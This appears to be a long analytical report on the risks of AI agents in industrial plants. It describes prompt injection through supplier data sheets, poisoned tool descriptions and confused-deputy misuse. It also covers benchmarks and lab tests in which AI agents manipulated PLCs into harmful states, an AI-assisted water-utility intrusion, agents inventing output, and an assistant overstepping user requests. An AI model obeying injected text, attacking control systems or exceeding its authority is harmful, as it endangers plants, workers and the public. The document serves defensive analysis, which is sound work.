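The oldest way to contain a physical cascade is to use larger buffers. If every rack on the panel line held 30 minutes of panels and had room for 30 more, the sander could stop for half an hour without stopping any other station. The drawback is that panels would take longer to reach the next inspection, so a false value could do harm for longer before anyone caught it. Suppose the painters are the first to notice that panels are soft. The four racks between them and the oven would hold two hours of panels, all possibly defective, compared with 48 minutes' worth in the original racks.

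Rate limits work on both routes. If the procurement agent in the example from Reid and colleagues had needed a person's approval to raise an order by more than 20%, it would have ordered materials for 12,600 units instead of 105,000. The surplus would have been 2,100 units instead of 94,500. The same limit would delay larger orders when demand really did jump, so a person has to be available to lift it.

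ASD's ACSC and its co-authors describe a case in which a small flaw makes agents replan repeatedly and hand vague subtasks to one another until the messages overload the system. Parts of the system fail, and agents fill the gaps with invented output that other agents accept as true. A circuit breaker, which is software that cuts a connection after a set number of failures, could stop this loop after, say, 20 hand-offs.

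The breaker has to block errors, not just detect them. Xie and colleagues built software that checks each claim in a message before other agents receive it. With full protection, 89% to 94% of runs ended without the planted error in the final result. When the software checked for false claims but didn't block or return them, the figure was 3%, barely above the 2% with no protection. A plant has much the same problem if its warnings go to a dashboard nobody acts on.

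Blocking the error takes time. Successful runs averaged 150 to 218 seconds with full protection, compared with 92 seconds when the agents just reviewed their own work, but self-review kept the error out of only 32% of runs. The oven could tolerate that delay, but a robot that has to avoid a collision could not. Breakers can also trip when nothing is wrong, and cutting off the agent that schedules the loading robot would starve the line, as a jam would.

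Using different models for different agents should reduce common-cause failures, but probably by less than the number of suppliers suggests. Reid and colleagues point out that models from different companies often share a basic design, much of their training data and similar training methods. If two models each miss 10% of bad values, both will miss the same 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if their errors overlap. The plant can measure how much their errors overlap by running both models on the same set of known faults. The drawback of using two models is that the plant has to maintain and test both.

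Staged updates limit how many sites a bad change can reach. The company installs the new version at one plant, waits, and then moves on to the others. How long it should wait depends on how often a flaw would cause visible problems. If the new version goes wrong on 5% of days, a one-week trial has about a 70% chance of missing the problem, and a 30-day trial has a 21% chance. Either trial would miss a flaw that appears only with a winter product. Reid and colleagues recommend retesting any agent after an update. The other agents need checking too, because behavior that worked with the old version may not work with the new one.

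An independent measurement is the best-supported defence against a false value. In the maths experiment, Bu and colleagues added an agent that inspected the work. The inspector helped when it could see the original problem, but without it, the inspector changed no answers with two of the four models. Passing on the full message history did not make up for the missing problem, because the history also contained the error.

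The factory equivalent of the original problem is the panel itself. A quality agent cannot tell from the oven agent's log that the belt never slowed down, but it can tell from a hardness test on each batch. The measurement has to come from a separate instrument, for the same reason that safety layers should not share a sensor. Testing takes some time and uses up a few test pieces. The best place for it is probably right after the oven, because nearly all of the recovery in the maths experiment came at the first stage after the fault.

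### Could agents contain a disturbance faster than people?

Supporters of industrial agents can fairly object that people also let small problems grow. Suppose the sander jams, an operator notices after ten minutes, and clearing the jam takes another 20. The table shows that the line loses 78 station-minutes in a 30-minute stop like this. If an agent raises the alarm immediately, the stop lasts 20 minutes. The sander loses those 20 minutes, drilling and painting lose eight each, and trimming and packing keep running. The total lost time falls by more than half, to 36 station-minutes, although the stop is only a third shorter.

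Some simulations support this argument. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, agents ran a simulated factory with six modules around a conveyor. In one test, a section of the conveyor falsely reported that it had moved a plate. A central agent with a view of the whole factory sent plates around the blocked section in all ten runs, although nobody had programmed a response to that fault. Teams without a central agent did not always manage this, and neither did a single agent that controlled everything. Software gave the agents a description of the factory's state at every turn, and they would lose this advantage if the description were false.

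Vyas and Mercangöz estimated the cost of 20 fault scenarios in a simulated chemical plant. Under their assumptions, doing nothing cost $399,000 in total. With three of the four models, agents whose proposals were checked recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that.

Both results compare agents with other agents or with no response, but real plants have human operators. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* notes that recovery still relies heavily on operators, especially for faults that the control system's designers did not plan for. To show that agents are faster, researchers would have to give agents and trained operators the same faults and time both.

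Tests of these agents often pause the simulated process while the models respond. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), agents regulated the temperature of a pair of heaters while a fan disturbed one of them. The researchers tested this on real laboratory hardware and in emulation, and they paused the emulated system for 30 seconds at a time to allow for the models' delay. Thirty seconds is much shorter than a 12-minute buffer, so agents could well be quick enough to keep a production line moving.

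Speed also helps a mistake spread. If a person had to type in the order for 105,000 units, the delay might give someone time to question it. A plant can let an agent raise alarms immediately and reroute panels within fixed limits, but make it wait for approval before it places an unusually large order or changes a value that other agents use.

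## Cybersecurity: hijacked agents and attackers' agents

An attacker may hijack a plant's own AI agent or use a different agent to attack the plant. The plant's operators can limit the first threat by restricting their agent, but they cannot control which tools an attacker uses.

Researchers have easily hijacked LLM agents, though mainly in tests with files and email. Attackers' agents have moved real equipment in a laboratory. In one real intrusion, an attacker used commercial AI models to look for a way into a water utility's control systems but failed to get in.

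### How an outsider can misuse the plant's own agent

Plants have traditionally protected their controllers by using firewalls to separate the control network, which carries machine commands, from the office network, which receives emails and supplier documents. Many controllers need this protection because they execute any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it.

The oven agent links outsiders to the oven because it reads resin data sheets that they write and has write access to the oven. A firewall is little help because the plant has approved both connections, and the traffic looks like an ordinary document coming in and an ordinary setpoint going out.

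The weakness arises because an LLM receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a data sheet as if the plant's engineers had written it. A conventional program that extracted the cure time from the same sheet would ignore that sentence. Developers can mark which text has priority, as ASD's ACSC and its co-authors recommend, but this only makes the LLM less likely to follow instructions from an untrusted source.

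| Route | Example at the curing oven |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A data sheet contains a hidden instruction to slow the belt. |
| Poisoned tool description | An update to the tool that reads cure records adds a false rule about oven temperature to its description. |
| Falsified data | An intruder alters the cure records so that good panels look soft. |
| Stolen credentials | Someone copies the agent's key and sends setpoints in its name. |

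An employee can attempt prompt injection too. In one of ASD's ACSC's scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, although the insider does not. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A worker who is not allowed to change the oven's temperature might get the agent to do it.

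A poisoned tool description works because an agent relies on descriptions to decide when and how to use its tools. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight language models in *When the Manual Lies*. They hid a harmful instruction in the descriptions of 32 tools and gave the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising a document. They ran each case five times on an isolated computer and checked for evidence of harm, such as a deleted file. Depending on the model, the agent carried out the hidden instruction in 72% to almost 100% of runs on average. Every model also completed more than 90% of the users' requests, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

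The attack worked 95% of the time when the researchers altered the description of an established tool, compared with 83% when they introduced a new one. A plant that examines a tool carefully once and then accepts every update automatically is exposed to the more effective version of the attack.

A filter for malicious text lowered the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 84% for GPT-4o and did not lower it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hidden instructions were hard to detect because they looked like normal requirements of the tool. Some agents noticed the damage afterwards and tried to undo it, for instance by restoring a deleted file. That would be less useful at the oven, because curing a panel is irreversible.

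The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist attacks better. But Liu and colleagues found that the most capable models were often the most vulnerable, because they followed every detail of a description. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily be harder to hijack.

An attacker can misdirect the agent by falsifying its data, without giving it any instructions. If the cure records make good panels look soft, the agent will raise the temperature, and its log will show a sensible reason. Falsified readings can be harder to detect than a drifting sensor because an intruder can make them agree with one another. Heater power readings might expose a faulty temperature sensor, but they won't expose false temperatures if the intruder has altered both to match. A manual hardness test is safer because the intruder cannot change the panel over the network.

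An attacker who steals an agent's credentials doesn't have to fool the model. An agent identifies itself to other software with a secret key, and anyone who copies the key can send commands as the agent. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that theft is easier when a key never changes or several agents share it. The theft can also go unnoticed for a long time, because the log shows an approved agent taking permitted actions.

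Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites an IBM study in which 13% of the responding organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those organisations, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches were of business systems, so they are weak evidence of how often attackers hijack factory agents, but they suggest that organisations often connect AI before deciding what it may access.

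### What attackers have lacked

Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. The security company Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. One reason is that attackers need knowledge of the process, as well as access, to damage a machine.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes two attacks in Israel that show the difference such knowledge makes. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration tampered with the cooling system, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The other attack used malware aimed at water plants, but a programming mistake made it delete itself, and its developers had never finished the part meant to alter the plants' process. The article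 does not attribute either attack to AI.

LLMs could narrow this gap because their training text covers refrigeration, chemistry and control engineering. TechTarget reports that Katell Thielemann, a Gartner analyst, worries that anyone determined enough can now use AI to learn how a control loop works from public drawings and manuals. But general knowledge may not be enough to affect a particular machine, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can use it to do so.

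### PLCBench: from access to a physical effect

*PLCBench*, published in August 2026, assumes that an intruder can already reach a PLC over the network. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different makers to four simulated processes: a tank, a heater, a vessel in which level and temperature affect each other, and a set of four linked tanks. They gave each agent a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as overheating it, but did not tell the agent which protocol the PLC used, what its program did or which stored values controlled the equipment.

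Five language models attempted every combination of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each run ended after 100 actions or an hour. An agent succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 continuous seconds. Conventional software judged this from independent records, so an agent's own claim of success did not count.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's data service | 191 |
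| Read data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote any value to it | 141 |
| Wrote a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept it in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Overall, 31% of runs succeeded. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192. GPT 5.5 reached the goal at least once with each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process, but in all three attempts with only nine of them. The researchers counted refusals as failures, so a low score may partly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

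Many runs failed early because the agent could not work out how to communicate with an unfamiliar PLC, but this protection may not last. When the researchers put the processes behind one common protocol on a software PLC, the agent wrote a value that affected the process in all 60 runs. They say unfamiliar protocols slow an agent down, and warn plants not to treat them as a security barrier.

Almost every agent that could read data could also write it. The researchers had deliberately left the PLCs writable, so this result reflects their configuration as much as the agents' skill. In a similarly configured plant, an intruder who could read data would face almost no further barrier to making changes.

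Many of the later failures happened because the PLC's own program kept pushing the process back toward normal. In the heater example, the protective trip acted above 135 °C, but the harmful state began at 130 °C. Agents wrote a relevant value in 36 heater runs and kept the temperature above 130 °C for long enough in 20 of them. The curing oven has a similar gap below its 210 °C limit.

More information about the process also made attacks more successful. The researchers repeated three of the tasks on two of the PLCs, this time giving the agents extra measurements. Among runs that wrote a relevant value, the success rate rose from 44% to 64%. Detailed data helps operators too, so the researchers suggest separating read access from write access rather than hiding the data.

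The experiment leaves out much of what would happen in a factory. The agents did not have to break into the network, no operators tried to stop them, and no physical equipment was at risk. However, the agents had to stop after an hour, a limit that a real attacker would not have. The researchers proposed several defences but did not test them.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

On 6 October 2026, the US consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published preliminary results from tests that included the route to the controllers. The firm used an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with office and production networks, PLCs, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robot arm. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. The firm told the AI models which parts of the network were in scope and gave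 them general directions, but no program code or engineering documents.

The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one test, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

The agents also recovered from mistakes. During the SCADA test, a model altered the wrong version of the operators' screen, noticed that nothing had changed, and then found the right one. It also discovered that a single SCADA gateway had open, trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. The model reasoned that it could send commands to the controllers while making the operators' screens show something else. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* (2026) points out that this was an inference, and that the test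 did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator.

People had to approve every use of a security weakness and every action that could have a physical effect. This was a sensible precaution in a room with a robot arm, but reviewers can also keep an agent from wasting time or damaging the equipment it needs. The tests therefore don't show how well the same models would have done alone.

Outsiders cannot easily check the results either. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the test network, and nobody has independently repeated the tests. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the firm used two advanced models from leading suppliers but declined to name them. Eight successes out of eight are also weak evidence of reliability unless we know how many attempts each took.

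Booz Allen sells a range of AI-based security products called Vellox (Help Net Security, *Booz Allen’s Vellox brings AI vs. AI defense to protect critical infrastructure*, 2026). In September it added a product that lures attackers' agents towards decoys. The firm says that its countermeasures reduced the agents' success by more than 95% in its own tests (ExecutiveBiz, *Booz Allen*). It gains if customers find both the threat and the remedy convincing, but the results are plausible, partly because *PLCBench* found similar abilities at the controller itself.

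*PLCBench* let agents act without human approval but started them at the PLC, while Booz Allen's tests covered the route to the PLC but kept people in charge of the dangerous steps. Neither shows an agent carrying out a complete attack on a factory alone. In a separate report in September, Booz Allen concluded that a leading model could take over a whole network without human direction, but that does not amount to controlling an industrial process.

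Results about planning need even more caution. The security company Frenos reported that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* adds that the models worked from information Frenos supplied and sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. The *PLCBench* runs show that a plan can fail in many ways before it has a physical effect.

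### A real intrusion at a Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area, and stole large amounts of data. Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, helped investigate the intrusion at the utility. It examined more than 350 files the attacker had left behind, most of which were malicious programs written by AI. Dragos describes the intrusion in *AI in the Breach*.

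The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. After the attacker entered the utility's office network, Claude surveyed it and found a server that linked the business systems to industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in operational technology, but Claude identified the server as an important target because it might lead to the utility's control systems. Claude then made many automated attempts to log in.

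All the attempts failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. It also saw no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment. The AI mainly saved the attacker time by finding the connection to OT within hours and turning publicly known methods into working tools. Dragos says that its investigators do not currently see fully autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems, and that some public discussion has exaggerated the danger.

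This single case is the best evidence of what attackers have done outside a laboratory. It shows that a breach of an office network can lead to an attempted attack on machinery, even when the attacker wasn't looking for any. It also shows that an ordinary login screen can stop an attack that uses AI if the password is hard to guess.

Over about six months in 2026, other attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. According to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI.

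### Zones, conduits and one-way links

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. One of its main ideas is to divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to connect them only through controlled routes called conduits. A conduit carries only explicitly allowed communication.

At the curing-oven plant, the oven's PLC and SCADA could form one zone, the robot cell a second and the AI agent a third. The agent's zone would have one conduit to the command check and another that brings in the robot's status. Someone who hijacked the agent could ask for a different oven temperature but could not send commands to the robot. The safety instrumented system would sit in a zone that the agent cannot reach.

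If its agent only reads data or makes recommendations, a plant can go further and install a data diode, which has a transmitter on the control network and a receiver outside it, with no path in the other direction. Even a fully hijacked agent cannot send anything to the oven through the diode, but it can still give bad advice that an operator might follow.

An agent with write access needs a route back to the machinery, so a one-way link is not enough. The plant can instead use a broker, a server between the zones that passes on approved kinds of messages. The agent leaves a request for 183 °C on the broker, and the command check collects it. The agent and the oven never connect directly, so an intruder cannot use such a connection to explore the control network. But the broker will still deliver a harmful request if it has the right format.

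The plant can also keep untrusted text away from the agent that has write access. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors recommend splitting duties between agents, for example between a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the oven, the Reader might read a resin data sheet and pass on only the cure time. Conventional software would check that this was a number between 45 and 72 minutes before sending it to the Actuator, which controls the belt. An instruction hidden in the data sheet might still change the number from 50 to 70, but an instruction to ignore an alarm would not reach the Actuator. Genuine warnings in the data sheet would also be blocked, unless the engineers had provided a field for them.

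The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If a plant applied this advice to machinery, it could let an agent send commands to an oven only if other safeguards prevented harm from even the worst command the agent was allowed to send.

### Identities, short-lived permissions and monitoring

Each agent should have its own digital identity, with a key that no other agent uses. If the oven agent and the maintenance agent share a key and someone steals it, investigators cannot tell from the log which agent sent a command, and the plant cannot cancel the key without stopping both agents. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also recommend a register of approved agents, so that other software can refuse any agent or key not listed.

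Short-lived permissions make a stolen key less useful. The oven agent could receive write access for 15 minutes when a new batch arrives, instead of having it permanently. The software should recheck the permission with every command. A hijacked agent can still do harm within those 15 minutes.

Expiring permissions can also cause trouble in a process that takes an hour. If the agent raises the temperature for a cold batch and its permission then expires, it can't lower the temperature after the batch has gone. The plant therefore needs to decide in advance who or what will restore the normal setting.

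Monitoring has to cover the industrial process as well as the network. InfoCom reports that the agents in Booz Allen's tests became less visible when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that the network already trusted. A security system that looks for unfamiliar software might not detect them. A change in belt speed with no new batch on the schedule would be suspicious no matter which account made it. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors add that agents should not be able to write to their own logs, since an attacker who controlled the agent could erase the evidence.

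Some attacks will succeed anyway. Booz Allen recommends keeping tested backups of controller programs and settings and practising how to restore them. A backup is useful only if it predates the intrusion. The plant also has to decide what to do with panels it made while an intruder could have altered the records, because restoring the oven does not prove those panels are sound.

### Do existing standards already cover AI?

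Some specialists think AI changes little about industrial security. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, told Food Engineering that a plant following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI", because the standard's zones will block any communication the plant has not allowed. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation said that AI does not fundamentally change how companies should manage cybersecurity. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also advise organisations to deal with AI within their existing security frameworks.

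Booz Allen's results seem to point the other way. Firewalls and network separation delayed the agents or blocked some of their actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one test a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The agents often then tried another method or found another route, and they still met every objective.

But Reynolds was discussing AI built into a plant's own control system, while Booz Allen tested AI that attacks from outside. The laboratory network also had weaknesses that a careful operator would remove. Help Net Security reports that the agents relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Partial defences did not stop these agents, but that is weaker evidence about a plant that applies all of ISA/IEC 62443. Booz Allen or an independent laboratory could resolve much of this uncertainty by running the same agents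 against two versions of the network, one of which met the standard in full.

The standard probably protects well against attackers' agents, as long as plants follow it. So far those agents have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, and one in Mexico was kept out because its login attempts failed. But many plants fall far short of the standard. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that many OT environments have little protection beyond a list of their devices and a usually false belief that they are cut off from other networks.

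Reynolds's argument is weaker when the agent has been hijacked. Zones can stop an agent from contacting an outside server, but a harmful instruction may arrive in a file the plant has allowed in, and the resulting command leaves through an approved conduit, so neither breaks a network rule. The plant therefore has to restrict what the agent may do with text from outsiders, as well as where it may connect.

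Both threats can move too quickly for people to respond in time. A security team that needs half an hour to investigate an alarm would have been too late to stop the 16-minute intrusion. Letting software respond by itself would be faster, but it carries its own risk.

### When the defender interrupts production

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm built the defensive agent that Pogorelec described earlier. It uses reinforcement learning, not an LLM, to decide from six packet counts whether to reboot equipment. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) tests the agent on an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. The agent can do nothing, or it can reset one computer, one tank process or the whole system.

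The agent learns to minimise its total penalty. It receives a penalty when an intruder advances, a large one when an intruder corrupts a tank process, and another whenever it takes a defensive action. The agent cannot see the intruder, so it estimates how far an attack has probably progressed and acts when the expected damage outweighs the penalty for a reset. The best version did almost as well against three types of attack as a defender that could see everything. Pogorelec points out that this version relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real plant would not have.

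Le and Stadler acknowledge that a reset can temporarily disrupt production and that they have not yet considered operational safety. A penalty for each reset makes the agent less likely to act, but the penalty would be the same whether the curing oven was empty or full of panels.

False alarms could make such an agent more disruptive than the intruders. If it made a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, and wrongly ordered a reset in 0.1% of them, the plant would have about three unnecessary interruptions a day, even without an attack. An intruder who learned what triggers a reset could also stop production repeatedly without reaching a PLC.

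A safer approach is to automate only the responses that leave the process running. Software could immediately withdraw the oven agent's write access and close its conduit, and the PLC would keep holding the last temperature. If the intruder had already changed that temperature, someone would have to correct it, so the software should alert an operator at the same time. The operator could then check what is in the oven before resetting the PLC.

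The estimates behind the KTH agent could help with that decision. Pogorelec suggests a display that shows the probability that an intruder has taken over each computer. A plant could build this display without reinforcement learning. An operator who saw a 90% probability for the SCADA server and 5% for the oven PLC could disconnect the server and let the panels finish curing.

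## Over-reliance: what happens to the people who supervise the agent

An operator deciding whether to disconnect a server or let the panels finish curing needs to know what is in the oven and how to run it by hand. Working with an agent can erode both kinds of knowledge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits decades before AI agents operated machinery.

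Bainbridge argued that engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest, the rare and difficult cases, to people. Operators then lose the routine work that kept them in practice, so when something goes wrong, they need more skill than usual but have less than they used to. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

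### Four ways supervision weakens

Automation bias makes people follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems it has not flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions on a data-labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the oven's operator can approve a proposal with one click but has to type a reason to refuse it, the screen encourages approval.

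Even an operator who distrusts the agent will find it hard to watch for a rare fault. Bainbridge cites studies showing that highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also lose awareness of the process. Someone who runs an oven by hand knows that thick panels went in at 14:00 and that the last batch needed extra heat, while an operator whose agent made those decisions has to reconstruct them. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over from an agent in an emergency does not have that time.

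Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing around the target. At the oven, an operator who had forgotten the hour's delay might raise the temperature five times before seeing the effect of the first change, just as the impatient agent did. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned those skills.

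Operators can also have too much to do. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They advise plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. For example, if software checks 50 machines every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of checks, it will produce 84 false alarms a week. If the machines have one real fault a week, an operator who ignores every alarm will be right 84 times out of 85.

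Requests for approval can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents involving AI agents and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information, for instance by showing a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A plant should therefore be wary of treating 1,000 approvals in a row as evidence that the agent deserves more authority.

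### How many dangerous proposals would get through?

Suppose an operator must approve every change the oven agent proposes. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the agent makes 200 proposals a day and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. That is 73,000 proposals a year, 73 of them dangerous. An operator who catches 90% of the dangerous proposals approves about 7 a year, and one who catches 50% approves about 37. The command check may stop some of these, but not those within its limits.

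Catching 90% of dangerous proposals would take a lot of work. If a careful review takes two minutes, 200 reviews take six hours and 40 minutes a day. A dangerous proposal arrives once every five days on average. If three operators share the reviews equally, each sees a dangerous one about every 15 days, after roughly 1,000 harmless ones.

A better agent might not help as much as its error rate suggests. If only 1 in 10,000 proposals were dangerous, the agent would make about 7 dangerous ones a year. But if this reassured the operators so much that they stopped checking, all 7 would get through, the same number as before.

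Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that people cannot audit a machine that handles thousands of data points a second, so they end up approving its actions without really checking them. It recommends reviewing the rules an agent works under instead of its individual actions. At the oven, the operator does have time to check each proposal, since one arrives only about every seven minutes, but has little reason to expect a problem.

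### How often people catch the errors

In the study closest to factory conditions, workers caught most of the AI model's errors. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. They judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, spending about ten seconds on each. The model gave every board a quality score. Workers who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the model's wrong predictions. Those who also saw a heatmap of the areas the model flagged as possibly defective overruled 96.9%.

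The model's stated accuracy implies that it misjudged only about five of the 200 boards, so each worker had few errors to catch. That rate, one error in 40, is still much higher than the one in 1,000 in the hypothetical oven example. The experiment took place in 2021 and used an image classifier, not an agent.

The workers must also have dismissed some of the model's correct warnings. With only the score to go on, they found 82.0% of the defective boards, while the model alone would have found 92.9%. With the heatmaps they found 93.0%, so even then human review barely improved the detection rate.

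The most direct test of approving an agent's actions gives a lower figure. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven.

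That figure partly reflects disagreement about what counts as excessive. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was harmless. Of the remaining actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file, participants blocked about 68% and allowed the rest. The participants were not trained operators and had no real money or equipment at stake.

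Trained specialists can do much worse when an AI suggestion they trust is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

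*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) is more encouraging. Nine of its studies found automation bias and four did not, but the evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the other studies used paid online workers who had no reason to be careful. The radiologists are an exception. A likely explanation is that a missing component is visible once a worker looks for it, whereas the category of a mammogram is a matter of judgement. If so, operators will catch a wrong belt speed more reliably than a wrong theory about why panels are soft.

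About 10 of the oven's 73 dangerous proposals would get through each year at the Siemens workers' rate, and about 29 would at the rate in Yan's experiment. Both figures are probably too low for a working plant, because errors there are far rarer than in the experiments, and Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked well for a long time. But an oven operator knows the process and has a strong interest in preventing a fire.

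### Evidence that skill fades

The best-known recent measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study, discussed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, followed 19 endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. The study compared only colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%.

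The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. It also included only nineteen doctors.

The result applies only partly to factories. It suggests that skilled people can get worse at a task they still perform regularly, after a fairly short time with AI. The size of the decline is a poor guide to how much skill oven operators would lose, because spotting a growth on live video is a different skill from steadying a temperature. Operators might lose more, since the endoscopists still did the whole procedure by hand, while an oven agent would take over the adjustments completely. But operators might also relearn a process with two setpoints quickly.

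CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that industrial staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, gives a similar warning about manual procedures. Both warnings are based on reasoning rather than measurements.

### Keeping operators able to intervene

Bainbridge suggested letting operators practice controlling the process by hand for a short period in every shift. The lost savings can be small. A plant that cut its steam use by 40% through AI control, as ENEOS Materials did, would still save 37.5% if operators ran it by hand for half an hour in each eight-hour shift.

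If hands-on practice is too risky, operators can use a simulator. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, though operators need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways of investigating a problem. Bainbridge did not test how much practice is enough.

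Operators also have to feel free to use what they have practised. ISACA says they need both training and authority to override the AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that operators working to a throughput target should be able to override it without harming their careers. An operator who loses a bonus whenever the line slows down will probably approve too many of the agent's actions, whoever takes the blame afterwards.

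**Independent instruments.** CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to wire displays of the main readings directly to the process, so that operators can still see them if the computer fails. A plain temperature gauge on the oven wall would serve this purpose if it had its own sensor and operators read it often enough to know what is normal.

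*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that reduces the number of requests a person must review by blocking forbidden actions, approving low-risk ones and sending only the rest to the person. The software sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. If such a filter sent the oven's operator only 20 of the 200 daily proposals but wrongly approved 10% of the dangerous ones, the operator would not get to review that 10%.

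| Arrangement | Dangerous proposals that get through in a year |
|---|---|
| Operator reviews all 200 a day and catches 90% | 7 |
| Operator reviews all 200 a day and catches 50% | 37 |
| Filter sends 20 a day and the operator catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them | 14 |

The filter helps if it makes an inattentive operator attentive, but it makes things worse if the operator was already careful. Yan's results cast doubt on that benefit. One group saw only ten requests, seven of them for actions beyond the task, and still blocked just 53.9% of the seven. Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action individually. Most of its rules required the assistant to ask, and participants then approved two-thirds of the excessive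 actions it asked about. The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show that fewer requests made people careless, but it does show that a shorter list isn't enough to make them catch excessive actions reliably.

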